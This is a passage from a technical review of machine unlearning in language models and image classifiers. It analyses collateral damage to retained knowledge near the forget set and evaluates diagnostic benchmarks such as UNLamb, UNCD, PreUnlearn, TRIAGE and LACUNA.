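Dolgova and Stich calculated the damage over a whole run for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Their model fits $n$ examples whose values contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Gradient ascent then runs for $T$ steps on one deleted example $x_f$. Each step multiplies the error on that example by $1 + 2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2$ and shifts the prediction for a retained example $x_q$ in proportion to $x_q \cdot x_f$. Compared with a retrained model, the average squared error on $x_q$ is higher by about

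$$(x_q \cdot x_f)^2 \left(\frac{(1 + 2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T - 1}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\right)^2 \sigma^2,$$

with a remainder that shrinks as $n$ grows.

The next table shows the excess error calculated from the formula, in units of $\sigma^2$, for vectors of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.05.

| Step | $x_q \cdot x_f = 0.9$ | $x_q \cdot x_f = 0.3$ | $x_q \cdot x_f = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 |
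| 10 | 2.06 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 20 | 26.6 | 2.95 | 0 |

The closer example always has nine times the excess error of the distant one, and both errors grow thirteenfold between steps 10 and 20. The distant example doesn't reach the closer one's step-10 error until between steps 18 and 19. An evaluator who tests only distant examples would notice the damage late, as with the real authors in Yang's runs.

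The formula contains the square of the dot product, whereas the one-step approximation contains the dot product itself. In this model, the noise in one example is unrelated to the noise in another, so the first-order effect nearly averages out and leaves the second-order term, which the approximation drops. Both predict no damage to a retained example at right angles to the forget example, but only the approximation predicts that a retained example can benefit.

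### Random labels and practice on retained examples

Some unlearning methods for classifiers train on the forget examples with random labels. Dolgova and Stich analysed this for logistic regression with at least as many weights as examples, drawing a new label by coin toss at every step. If the rows of $X_F$ are the forget examples and $z_t$ lists their logits after $t$ steps, the logit of a retained example differs from the retrained model's by

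$$\alpha_q^\top (z_T - z_0), \qquad \alpha_q = (X_F X_F^\top)^{-1} X_F x_q.$$

The coefficients $\alpha_q$ measure how much of $x_q$ lies in the directions of the forget examples. (The formula leaves out weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training and adds another term.) Suppose there is one forget example and its logit falls from 4 to 1. If a retained example also starts with a logit of 4 and has a coefficient of 0.8, its logit falls to 1.6, which lowers its probability from 0.98 to 0.83. With a coefficient of 0.1, its logit falls only to 3.7, and its probability barely changes.

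Training for longer does not bring this model closer to the retrained reference. With weight decay, its logits drift on average towards zero, where it would predict 50% for every example.

Adding ordinary training on the full retain set fixes only part of the problem. As weight decay approaches zero, the model comes to agree with the retrained reference on every retained training example. It can still disagree on an unseen example that lies partly in the direction of the forget set, because the random labels still determine the prediction in that direction. This fits NPO's results on SUITE, where scores rose on retain questions used in training and fell on unseen ones.

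### Damage near the forget set in neural networks

Neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions behind these formulas, but Dolgova and Stich saw the same pattern in image classifiers. When they used either gradient ascent or random labels to delete the digit 9 from a handwritten-digit classifier, the digits closest to 9 in the model's internal representation lost the most accuracy compared with retraining.

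They also removed half of the couch pictures from a 100-category classifier. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have changed without the deleted examples.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
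| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points across all retained images but by 33 points on the retained couches. Afterwards, the model recognised the deleted couches slightly better than the retained ones. Influence unlearning had an almost perfect overall retain score, but it lowered accuracy on retained couches by 25 points.

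Evidence from language models is less precise. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how far each retained example lay from the forget set in the model's representation, and found that ROUGE dropped more for closer examples. They compared the unlearned model with the original rather than with one retrained without the forget set, so some of the drop may not be collateral forgetting.

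### When every small update does damage

Chen and colleagues derive their threshold for unavoidable damage by asking for an update of length at most $R$ that raises the forget loss by at least $Q$ without raising the retain loss. Let $\phi$ be the angle between the average gradients $g_f$ and $g_r$, and suppose it is less than 90 degrees. The most effective harmless update follows the part of $g_f$ at right angles to $g_r$, and it raises the forget loss by $R\lVert g_f\rVert \sin\phi$. Collateral forgetting is therefore unavoidable when $Q$ exceeds this amount, which is equivalent to their condition

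$$g_r \cdot g_f > \sqrt{\lVert g_r\rVert^2 \lVert g_f\rVert^2 - \frac{Q^2 \lVert g_r\rVert^2}{R^2}}.$$

A harmless update can achieve half of the greatest possible forgetting per step if the angle is at least 30 degrees. Achieving 80% requires an angle of at least 53 degrees. Asking for less forgetting in each step makes retained knowledge easier to protect but lengthens the run. Chen and colleagues saw this trade-off in an image classifier, where stricter forgetting targets took fewer epochs but reduced retained performance more.

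In the same classifier, $g_r \cdot g_f$ rose over 25 epochs, so harmless updates became scarcer. Their algorithm stops when the condition holds. In one run it stopped shortly after retained performance had begun to fall, probably because the linear approximation had become inaccurate. They suggest stopping slightly before the threshold.

Another test used Llama-2-7B on a version of TOFU, with and without paraphrases of the forget data in the retain set. The average gradient dot product was 0.00061 with the paraphrases and 0.00040 without. These values depend on the lengths of the gradients, so they are useful mainly for comparing the two settings. Only the gradient difference method and one version of the new algorithm improved both forgetting and retention.

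The condition can miss local damage because $g_r$ is an average, so meeting it for the whole retain set does not protect each fact in the set. If an update lowers the loss on 99 retained examples by 0.01 each and raises it on one close neighbour by 0.9, the average loss falls slightly and the update counts as harmless.

### Popular and rare facts

Popular facts appear in many training documents, so they may share weights with more of the model's other knowledge. Borisiuk and colleagues built a benchmark, UNLamb, to test whether such facts are harder to remove. It contains 11,600 question-answer pairs from PopQA, a question set based on Wikidata. The researchers ranked the pairs by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects. They took the 5%, 10% or 15% of pairs with the fewest views as the rare forget set and the same share with the most views as the popular forget set, giving 582,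 1,160 or 1,750 pairs in each. The remaining pairs form the retain set.

Two smaller test sets cover retained facts that share a subject or an answer with the forget set. At the 10% level, they contain roughly 200 questions with a shared subject and 1,700 with a shared answer.

Before unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned Llama models on all 11,600 pairs. Only the model with eight billion parameters learned them well. The one- and three-billion-parameter models scored 0.13 and 0.34 on the retain set, so they had little knowledge to lose. The table gives ROUGE scores for the largest model after two epochs of unlearning on the 10% sets.

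| Target and method | Forget set | Shared subject | Shared answer | All retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Rare, gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.867 |
| Rare, gradient difference | 0.852 | 0.973 | 0.979 | 0.978 |
| Rare, NPO | 0.763 | 0.952 | 0.917 | 0.936 |
| Rare, RMU | 0.726 | 0.518 | 0.597 | 0.622 |
| Popular, before unlearning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
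| Popular, gradient ascent | 0.191 | 0.318 | 0.564 | 0.409 |
| Popular, gradient difference | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| Popular, NPO | 0.411 | 0.773 | 0.834 | 0.831 |
| Popular, RMU | 0.882 | 0.389 | 0.696 | 0.596 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove and that removing them does more damage to retained knowledge. With gradient ascent, the retain score was 0.409 for popular targets and 0.867 for rare ones. But the model had also forgotten far more of the popular facts, with a forget score of 0.191 compared with 0.633 for the rare ones, so the two runs had reached different stages of forgetting.

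Another of their runs makes the conclusion more doubtful. At a third of the learning rate, gradient ascent on the 15% popular set ended with a forget score of 0.499 and a retain score of 0.842. The 10% rare run produced less forgetting with nearly the same retention. Results differ by method as well, since NPO also removed more of the popular facts, while gradient difference and RMU removed less. On Gemma 7B, gradient ascent lowered the popular forget score only from 0.91 to 0.85 and left the retain score at 0.50. All these results come from a single random seed.

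Popular and rare facts also differ in when the model learned them. Before fine-tuning, the largest Llama model scored 0.536 on the 15% popular set and 0.051 on the rare set. It had therefore learned most of the rare facts only during the fine-tuning just before unlearning.

Results on the shared-subject and shared-answer sets partly support the idea that damage is local. For rare targets, gradient ascent damaged both sets more than retained facts in general. RMU harmed shared-subject facts more than the targets, lowering their scores below the forget scores. For popular targets, though, gradient ascent damaged shared-answer facts less than the average retained fact. These answers may be easier to guess, since the one-billion-parameter model scored about 0.35 on them before unlearning but only 0.13 on the whole retain set.

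The shared-subject sets are also puzzling. Facts about the same subject have the same page views, so the ranking should put nearly all of them in the same forget set. Many of the matches may therefore be different subjects with the same name.

### Narrow settings and missed damage

The learning rate mattered more than popularity in some UNLamb runs. On the 15% rare set, gradient ascent at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ left the model almost unchanged, with a forget score of 0.941 and a retain score of 0.985. Doubling the rate reduced these scores to 0.021 and 0.038. The researchers scored only the end of each two-epoch run, so they could not see whether the second run had forgotten selectively for a period before then. An intermediate rate might also have produced a usable model.

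A general benchmark would not have shown most of the damage on the 10% sets. When gradient ascent on popular facts cut the retain score from 0.989 to 0.409, MMLU accuracy fell only from 67.0% to 65.9%, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 78.8% to 74.9%. DUSK showed a similar gap between general ability and retained facts.

Part of the gap may come from the format, because MMLU is multiple-choice and UNLamb requires written answers. Fine-tuning may also contribute, because the model had just learned many of UNLamb's retained facts that way, and Chew and colleagues found that such facts disappear faster than pretrained ones.

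### Connected facts

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that the effect of a fact's connections depends on the unlearning method. They built networks of people, places and other entities that appear together in the Harry Potter books or in Wikipedia articles on US senators. They scored each question by how close the entities it names are to the most prominent ones, and tested four models.

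Before unlearning, the models answered the more connected questions more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After training on generic replacements for the forget text, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions on retained text, they became negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, between −0.14 and −0.25. This is plausibly because connected facts share weights with many other forget examples, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly. It fits the UNLamb results for gradient ascent on Llama, where the model lost popular facts faster than rare ones.

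To test for causation, Shah and colleagues rewrote questions to name more or fewer connected entities. After gradient ascent, adding entities to questions with few connections lowered recall from 0.13 to 0.04, and removing them from questions with many raised it from 0.37 to 0.62. But in their original wording, the questions with many connections had higher recall than those with few, which is the opposite of the reported correlation. The rewriting also changes the clues in the question, not how the model stores the fact. The experiment is therefore better evidence that wording affects recall than that connections cause forgetting.

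### Facts from the same passage

A developer may need to remove someone's birth date while keeping facts about their career that came from the same biography. Wu and colleagues tested this kind of selective removal with 862 facts about 100 fictitious people. They trained models on the same facts in different arrangements and measured selectivity with Norm-AUC, where 0.5 means no selectivity. The table shows the results for gradient ascent.

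| Training text | Facts to forget | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate text for each fact | 100 random facts | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| One passage per person | 100 random facts | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| One passage per person | All facts about 10 people | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| One passage per person, with a sentence for each fact | 100 random facts | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

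Gradient ascent was hardly selective when a passage mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. It worked better when the goal was to forget everything about a person, or when each fact had its own sentence within the passage. Wu and colleagues suggest that intertwined wording makes the model learn the facts together, which would align their gradients, but they did not measure the gradients.

The advantage of removing whole people was less clear late in the run. When Llama's forget score had fallen to 0.1, its retain score was 0.11 whether the targets were random facts or whole people. The retain score was 0.19 when each fact had a separate sentence.

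Norm-AUC also varied with the number of wordings per fact. On Gemma, it was 0.57 when every fact had one wording, 0.52 when only the facts to forget had three, and 0.69 when only the facts to keep had three. This suggests that training on several wordings of a fact makes it harder to erase, whether or not the developer wants to keep it.

These results come from fine-tuned models, and a developer cannot rearrange the pretraining text of a finished model. But the results do affect how to interpret benchmarks. Models learn TOFU's facts from separate question-answer pairs, so an unlearning method may look more selective on TOFU than it would on facts learned from ordinary prose. The size of this effect varies. On a version of TOFU with one long answer per author, gradient ascent on Llama scored 0.58, compared with 0.63 for separate pairs.

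### How the choice of forget set spreads the damage

The gradients used in unlearning depend on the forget set, so a poor choice of forget set can damage the wrong knowledge even if the method works as intended. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* tested this by training models to stop reciting 50 songs or books. The test splits each work into overlapping windows, each with a 100-character opening and a 100-character continuation. A window counts as extractable if the model assigns the exact continuation a probability of at least 0.001.

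The researchers built forget sets by searching training data for related text, either by keyword or by exact match. As a stress test, they also used the evaluated passages themselves. They ran SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL on the same forget sets. UNDIAL trains a model towards its own predictions with the target token made less likely. Each cell in the table gives the percentage reduction in extractable windows, first for the 50 chosen works and then for the other works, averaged over three models.

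| Forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, early training data | 10.5 / 18.7 | 98.2 / 83.5 | 32.8 / 35.5 |
| Keyword search, later training data | 6.8 / 20.1 | 92.9 / 86.5 | 37.4 / 48.2 |
| Exact matches, later training data | 7.9 / 20.6 | 84.5 / 79.0 | 34.8 / 44.3 |
| The evaluated passages | 100 / 84.9 | 100 / 84.1 | 67.5 / 66.1 |

With one set of text from a keyword search, the reduction ranged from 10.5% to 98.2% depending on the method, so SimNPO's weak result doesn't mean that the search found useless text. But whenever a method suppressed most of the chosen works, it also suppressed most of the other works. This happened even with the exact passages.

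The researchers suggest that different works share supporting text. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents in one corpus, including code files and reviews, and a new song can quote a poem from 1910. Alternatively, the updates may weaken recitation in general. Using the exact passages, UNDIAL removed 84% of the other works' extractable windows, but accuracy on factual questions about those works fell by only 2.6 percentage points and general ability did not fall. In that case, the affected neighbours would be other texts that the model can recite, whatever their subject.

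The forget sets differed in size as well as content, and larger sets meant more updates because the number of epochs was fixed. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of content. The results also come from the end of each run, so an earlier UNDIAL checkpoint might have been more selective.

### Practising nearby facts more often

If damage concentrates near the forget set, retention training should spend more time there. Xu, Qu and colleagues rank the retained examples by their distance from the forget set in the model's representation. An example at rank $k$ gets the sampling weight

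$$1 + \beta \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{k}{N}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of examples that count as nearby and $\beta$ sets the extra weight. With 1,000 retained examples, $N = 200$ and $\beta = 4$, the nearest example is almost five times as likely to appear in training as a distant one. The nearest 200 would make up 43% of the sample instead of 20%. The other 800 would then get 28% less practice, which could matter if they also need protection.

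The researchers calculate the distances only once, before training. On part of RWKU, 95% of the distances later changed by less than 2.8%, so the ranking stayed almost the same. The ranking might change more in a run that collapses.

The sampling was tested as the last addition to a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a model for refusing questions about knowledge it should forget and answering questions about knowledge it should retain. The table shows ROUGE scores on RWKU for Llama-3-8B with two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Adversarial prompts are indirect attempts to draw out the forgotten facts.

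| Measure | PPO, uniform | PPO, weighted | GRPO, uniform | GRPO, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour knowledge | 61.6 | 67.7 | 65.3 | 71.1 |
| Forget set, fill in the blank | 27.6 | 25.1 | 20.8 | 22.5 |
| Forget set, direct questions | 17.7 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| Forget set, adversarial prompts | 26.8 | 32.5 | 31.5 | 34.0 |

The original model scored 87.6 on neighbour knowledge, so weighted sampling recovered about a quarter of the loss in both cases. The average forget score hardly changed, although the models answered direct questions about the target less often and revealed more under adversarial prompts.

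That increase may reflect a basic risk of the approach. The retained examples that most need protection are those whose gradients align with the forget set's, so training on them also lowers the forget loss. Some may even restate the target fact. The increase could also be chance, since the comparison doesn't include variation between runs. A developer using weighted sampling should first remove retained examples that reveal the target, then check the result with indirect questions.

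Training on retained examples may not restore accuracy on unseen neighbours, so Dolgova and Stich's analysis suggests also changing the forget examples' training targets. They trained a small classifier on the retained images closest to the forget set and used its predictions in place of random labels. This brought accuracy to 97.4% on the retained couches (99.7% for the retrained reference) and 53.4% on the deleted couches (47.4% for the reference).

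The small classifier had to learn from nearby images. When it learned from random retained images instead, accuracy on the deleted couches fell to 20.0%, far below the reference. The method was less successful on new couches, where its accuracy was 43.0%, compared with 49.6% for retraining and 50.2% for random labels. The deleted images all came from one category, so a more varied forget set might need several small classifiers.

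## Methods for finding the damage

Average retain scores can hide losses near the forget set, so researchers have built four diagnostics that look for these losses more directly. UNCD scores a model on each concept separately, and PreUnlearn predicts damage from the texts before unlearning starts. TRIAGE compares a model's gradients before and after unlearning, and LACUNA checks whether a method changes the weights that hold the targeted facts.

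### Scoring each concept separately

Cognitive diagnosis comes from educational testing, where one exam question often requires several skills and a teacher wants to know which of them a student lacks. It starts from a table called the Q-matrix, which has a 1 where a question tests a concept and a 0 elsewhere. A diagnosis model then looks for the mastery levels $\theta_s$ of each student $s$ and the difficulties $\beta_i$ of each question $i$ that best predict the observed answers:

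$$P(s \text{ answers } i \text{ correctly}) = \sigma\Big(f\big((\theta_s - \beta_i) \odot Q_i\big)\Big).$$

Multiplying by the question's row $Q_i$ sets every untested concept to zero. The learned function $f$ can only rise with mastery, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. If a student answers questions on concept A correctly but fails those that need both A and B, the student's estimated mastery is high for A and low for B.

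In UNCD, Lang and colleagues treat every saved checkpoint as a student, which produces a curve for each concept instead of one curve for the whole forget set. Eight methods with four checkpoints each give only 32 students per base model, plus the original, so they created synthetic students by sampling from each checkpoint's answers.

The UNCD-Cyber benchmark tests whether a model has lost the ability to help with cyberattacks. GPT-4o rated security reports from 0 to 5 for relevance to attack skills. Reports rated 5 became the forget text, and those rated below 2 became the retain text. The reports in between were discarded, so the two sets are more clearly separated than they would be in a real unlearning request. GPT-4o also wrote about 34,000 multiple-choice forget questions, which the researchers tagged using a public catalogue of attack techniques. About 26,000 of them test a single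 technique, and 8,000 describe a scenario that involves about two. Another 2,000 questions cover ordinary computer science.

The researchers ran each method for one epoch on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and evaluated it after each quarter, except for the task vector, for which they used four lengths of fine-tuning. The table shows the final results for Llama. Mastery is the average over concepts, and fluency is a score from 1 to 10 for written answers.

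| Method | Forget accuracy | Mastery | Computer science | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.0 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 5.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.9 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 28.6 | 1.0 |
| Gradient difference | 16.8 | 21.1 | 30.2 | 59.8 | 4.0 |
| Gradient ascent with prediction penalty | 56.3 | 53.9 | 52.1 | 55.7 | 1.0 |
| NPO | 29.8 | 40.0 | 33.4 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| NPO with retain training | 50.1 | 48.0 | 55.3 | 60.0 | 5.2 |
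| NPO with prediction penalty | 57.4 | 48.8 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 1.0 |
| RMU | 58.7 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 61.1 | 5.4 |
| Task vector | 56.5 | 54.0 | 49.6 | 34.2 | 1.0 |

Average mastery adds little to plain accuracy, since their correlation is 0.93, but mastery of the separate concepts is more informative. Gradient difference brought forget accuracy down to 17%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but the model remained proficient in at least one category of attack skill while losing others almost entirely. Gradient ascent and NPO, each with a prediction penalty, ended within about one point of each other on accuracy, but gradient ascent reached its score mainly by losing one category, while NPO weakened several. Lang and colleagues report that NPO with ordinary retain training weakened all the categories fairly evenly over the four checkpoints, although they also name one that it left largely intact.

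As on DUSK, a general test did not reveal most of the damage to knowledge near the forget set. Gradient difference lowered the model's MMLU score by only 2 points, but lowered its score on computer science, the subject closest to the forget set, by 27 points.

UNCD can also miss severe damage because it is based on multiple-choice answers. Gradient ascent with the prediction penalty lowered forget accuracy by less than 6 points and mastery by about 3, but fluency dropped to 1.0, the lowest possible score. The concept curves would show almost no change in this model, even though it could no longer write a coherent answer.

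It is unclear how much the diagnosis model itself contributes. For computer science, Lang and colleagues use the accuracy on each concept's questions, because each question tests only one concept. The same method would work for the 26,000 forget questions that each test a single technique, but the paper doesn't compare the two approaches. A diagnosis model should help most with scenario questions, or when there are too few questions to score every concept directly.

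The validation mostly shows that UNCD is internally consistent. One check tests whether, in a pair of checkpoints, the one with higher estimated mastery of a concept also does better on that concept's questions, but the estimate was derived from those same questions. The researchers also fitted two different diagnosis models and, as a cheaper option, had GPT-4o judge mastery from 100 answers. The three methods gave broadly similar rankings of the checkpoints, but their mastery estimates could differ greatly. After NPO on Mistral, average mastery was 21.5% under one diagnosis model and 3.7% under the other. Some published confidence intervals don't contain their own averages, so small differences in mastery deserve little weight.

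Lang and colleagues then used the diagnosis to continue unlearning. Their follow-up procedure, UNCD-Agent, has three steps:

1. Find unlearned models whose forget accuracy is still well above 25%.
2. Choose a concept that the diagnosis shows has survived.
3. Have GPT-4o produce new forget text on that concept, and unlearn again.

They applied it to four of the Llama models and three of the Mistral models, choosing one concept for each base model. Mastery of the chosen concepts fell, with a slight loss of general ability. They report no control run with the same number of extra steps on the original forget text, so the improvement may come partly from longer training. Selecting models by accuracy also excludes those for which the diagnosis would be most useful, such as the gradient-difference model that scored 17% and still had a category intact.

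### Predicting damage before the run

A developer with several possible forget sets would like to know which one is riskiest before unlearning anything. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, try to predict this from the texts alone. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics by similarity of meaning and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They then ran gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL on each of the 100 forget sets, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured how much the model's perplexity rose in three layers:

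- **L1** is the forget set itself.
- **L2** is other text on the same topic.
- **L3** is text on the other nine topics.

With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose by a factor of 5.2 in L1, 3.8 in L2 and 2.4 in L3. The order was the same in all six combinations of model and method, although NPO and UNDIAL raised L1 perplexity by only 5% to 65%. Damage was therefore greatest near the forget set but extended beyond its topic.

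These increases in perplexity overstate the loss of usable knowledge. Su and colleagues also tested the gradient-ascent runs on Llama with multiple-choice questions they wrote about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points in L1, 3.6 in L2 and 2.9 in L3, from starting levels of about 60%. On the distant topics, the model lost only about one in twenty of its correct answers, even though perplexity more than doubled.

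The prediction target is the rise in loss on an evaluated text divided by the rise on the forget set:

$$\rho = \frac{\ell_e^{\text{after}} - \ell_e^{\text{before}}}{\ell_f^{\text{after}} - \ell_f^{\text{before}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the evaluated text was unaffected, 1 means it was damaged as much as the forget set, and anything above 1 means it was damaged more. For gradient ascent on Llama, the average perplexities give values of about 0.81 for text on the same topic and 0.54 for text on distant topics, so even unrelated text was damaged more than half as much as the forget set.

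The predictor takes 80 numbers describing the forget set, the evaluated set and the relation between them, such as passage length, variety of vocabulary and distance in meaning. It uses neither the language model's gradients nor any results obtained after unlearning. Su and colleagues trained three standard regression methods on nine of the topics, repeatedly leaving one topic out for testing, and kept the tenth for a final test. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that a prediction explains, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

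| Model and method | Left-out topics, best regression | Same regression on the tenth topic | Best of the three on the tenth topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The middle column of results gives the fairest estimate of how well prediction would work in practice, because a developer would have to choose the regression before seeing the new topic. Accuracy on the new topic is high for UNDIAL and moderate for the other two methods. NPO may be harder to predict partly because of how the target is defined. If unlearning raises forget-set perplexity by only 5%, the denominator of $\rho$ is about 0.05, so an error of 0.01 in the numerator changes $\rho$ by 0.2.

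The most predictive feature was the distance between the average meaning of the forget set and that of the evaluated set, with more damage when the two were closer. Forget sets made of long or very similar passages also did more damage. On Llama, predictions from distance and other simple measures of the two averages had a rank correlation with the actual damage of 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. Predictions from all 80 features had correlations of 0.54, 0.56 and 0.59, so for UNDIAL a developer could do as well with the simple measures alone.

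Elsewhere the paper reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models, from what it describes as the same test. It doesn't explain the difference, so the lower figures are safer to rely on.

All the runs used five epochs and the same learning rate, so the predictor forecasts the damage at the end of a run with those settings. It cannot show when the damage occurs or whether stopping earlier would avoid it.

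### Comparing gradients before and after

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* looks for damage inside the model. TRIAGE needs the original model, an unlearned checkpoint and three bodies of text: the forget text, adjacent text from the same field that the model should keep, and generic text from Wikipedia. For each body of text $C$ and each weight $\theta_i$, it computes the average squared gradient of the loss:

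$$\hat{F}_i(C; \theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \ell(x; \theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

The result is large when a small change to that weight would strongly affect the loss on $C$. The list of these values over the weights is the model's Concept Fisher, or CoFi. TRIAGE then measures how far the list has moved between the original weights $\theta$ and the unlearned weights $\theta'$:

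$$\Delta\text{CoFi}(C) = \frac{\lVert \hat{F}(C; \theta) - \hat{F}(C; \theta') \rVert}{\lVert \hat{F}(C; \theta) \rVert} \times 100\%.$$

With just two weights whose values went from (3, 4) to (3, 4.5), the shift would be 0.5/5, or 10%. Let $g$ be the shift on generic text divided by the larger of the other two shifts. TRIAGE applies the following rules in order:

1. If every shift is below 1.5%, the update was ineffective (a "no-op").
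2. If $g$ is at least 0.75 and the generic shift is above 1%, the update was globally destructive.
3. If the forget text shifted more than the adjacent text, the update was partially localised.
4. Otherwise, it was collateral-dominant, meaning that the adjacent text shifted at least as much as the target.

The researchers applied 12 unlearning methods to four models, using the WMDP forget text on biology and cybersecurity.

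| Class | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-32B | Zephyr-7B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Partially localised | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Collateral-dominant | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 19 |
| Globally destructive | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 13 |

Only four of the 48 checkpoints changed the target more than its neighbours, and that count is uncertain because in three of the four, the confidence intervals for the forget and adjacent shifts overlap. For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the shifts were 7.0% and 6.0%, with margins of 0.3 and 1.2 points. The researchers also chose the 1.5% floor and the 0.75 cut-off themselves, although any cut-off between 0.66 and 0.85 would have given the same classes.

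The class depends on the model as well as the method. RMU was ineffective on Qwen, partially localised on both Llama models and collateral-dominant on Zephyr. Each method used the same learning rate on all four models, so some of these differences may arise because the rate was too low for one model and too high for another.

The size of a CoFi shift is a poor guide to the severity of the damage. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent raised the perplexity of the forget text by a factor of about $10^{72}$ and shifted its CoFi by 4%, while DPO raised perplexity by a factor of about $10^{31}$ and shifted CoFi by 8%. The measure can also miss damage entirely. On MUSE's News corpus, the method SPUL raised the perplexity of generic text more than twentyfold on both Llama models, yet TRIAGE classed both checkpoints as ineffective.

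### When gradients and answers disagree

The researchers compared the CoFi shifts with accuracy on multiple-choice questions, using WMDP for the forget score and related MMLU subjects for the adjacent one. The results of the two measures usually matched at the extremes. Ineffective updates left accuracy almost unchanged, and all 13 globally destructive ones substantially reduced general ability. The results differed on whether the damage was concentrated on the target. Across the 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between forget and adjacent damage measured by CoFi correlated at only −0.13 with the gap measured by accuracy. After DPO, adjacent text had shifted by 18% and forget text by 8%, but accuracy had fallen by 7% on adjacent questions and 9% on forget questions, relative to the original model.

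In other cases, CoFi indicated damage while accuracy barely changed. On Qwen, 11 of the 12 checkpoints answered the WMDP questions at least as well as the original model, and TRIAGE classified six of those 11 as collateral-dominant. On Zephyr, the method Obliviate shifted the forget text by 7% and the adjacent text by 9%, although every accuracy score stayed within two points of the original.

The questions may be missing a loss that another test would reveal, or CoFi may be detecting changes in the weights that don't affect behaviour. The researchers write that their data "does not settle" which explanation is right.

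Their perplexity results make the second explanation less likely for these checkpoints. After NPO on Qwen, perplexity rose by a factor of about $10^{40}$ on the forget text and $10^{30}$ on the adjacent text. After Obliviate on Zephyr, it rose by factors of about $10^4$ and $10^3$. The models had clearly become worse at predicting those documents, even though they could still pick the right option in a quiz. Fan and colleagues' comparison of multiple-choice and written answers suggests having the models write about the adjacent subject next. With only 40 questions from each set, the quiz could also have missed a moderate drop.

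Any method would look selective if the adjacent text were too different from the forget text. On MUSE's Books corpus, NPO shifted the forget text by 13% on Llama-3.1-8B and the adjacent text by only 0.03%. But when the researchers compared the 10,000 weights most sensitive to each body of text, the adjacent text shared 75% of them with generic English and only 54% with the forget text. They therefore treat such a result on this corpus as weaker evidence of selective unlearning than the same result on WMDP would be.

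The researchers also tested whether the classes were stable. Cutting the sample from 200 texts to 52 left the class unchanged for the three methods they checked. This shows that the measurement is repeatable. However, nobody knows where these models store their hazardous knowledge, so they could not confirm that CoFi had located the change correctly.

### Putting facts in known places

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved that problem by deciding in advance which weights would hold the facts. They took 1,200 invented people with details such as email addresses, birth cities and driver's licence numbers, and divided them into six groups. Each group got its own mask, a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. They then continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters. Whenever a training example concerned someone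 in a group, the training program set the gradient to zero outside that group's mask, so the example could change only the weights inside it. Ordinary text updated all the weights.

When the mask covered 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised enough details to be useful. At 5%, both did, and their general abilities stayed close to those of the original models. The researchers kept only people whose details the model could recall. They used three groups for the forget set and three for the retain set, so the facts to be forgotten had been written into different weights from the facts to be kept.

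After unlearning, the researchers scored every weight by how much it had changed, or by how far the change reversed what the model had learned about the invented people. Localisation precision is the AUC of this score for separating weights inside the forget masks from those outside, so 0.5 means that the changes were unrelated to the masks. They tried several scores and reported the highest AUC for each method, which favours the methods.

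They tested three existing methods. SimNPO can change any weight, AlphaEdit edits layers that earlier research linked to factual recall, and MemFlex uses gradients to pick the parts of the model to update. For comparison, they built an oracle that runs gradient difference but can change only the weights inside the forget masks. The table shows the larger model's results for email addresses, with exact memorisation and answer probability in percent.

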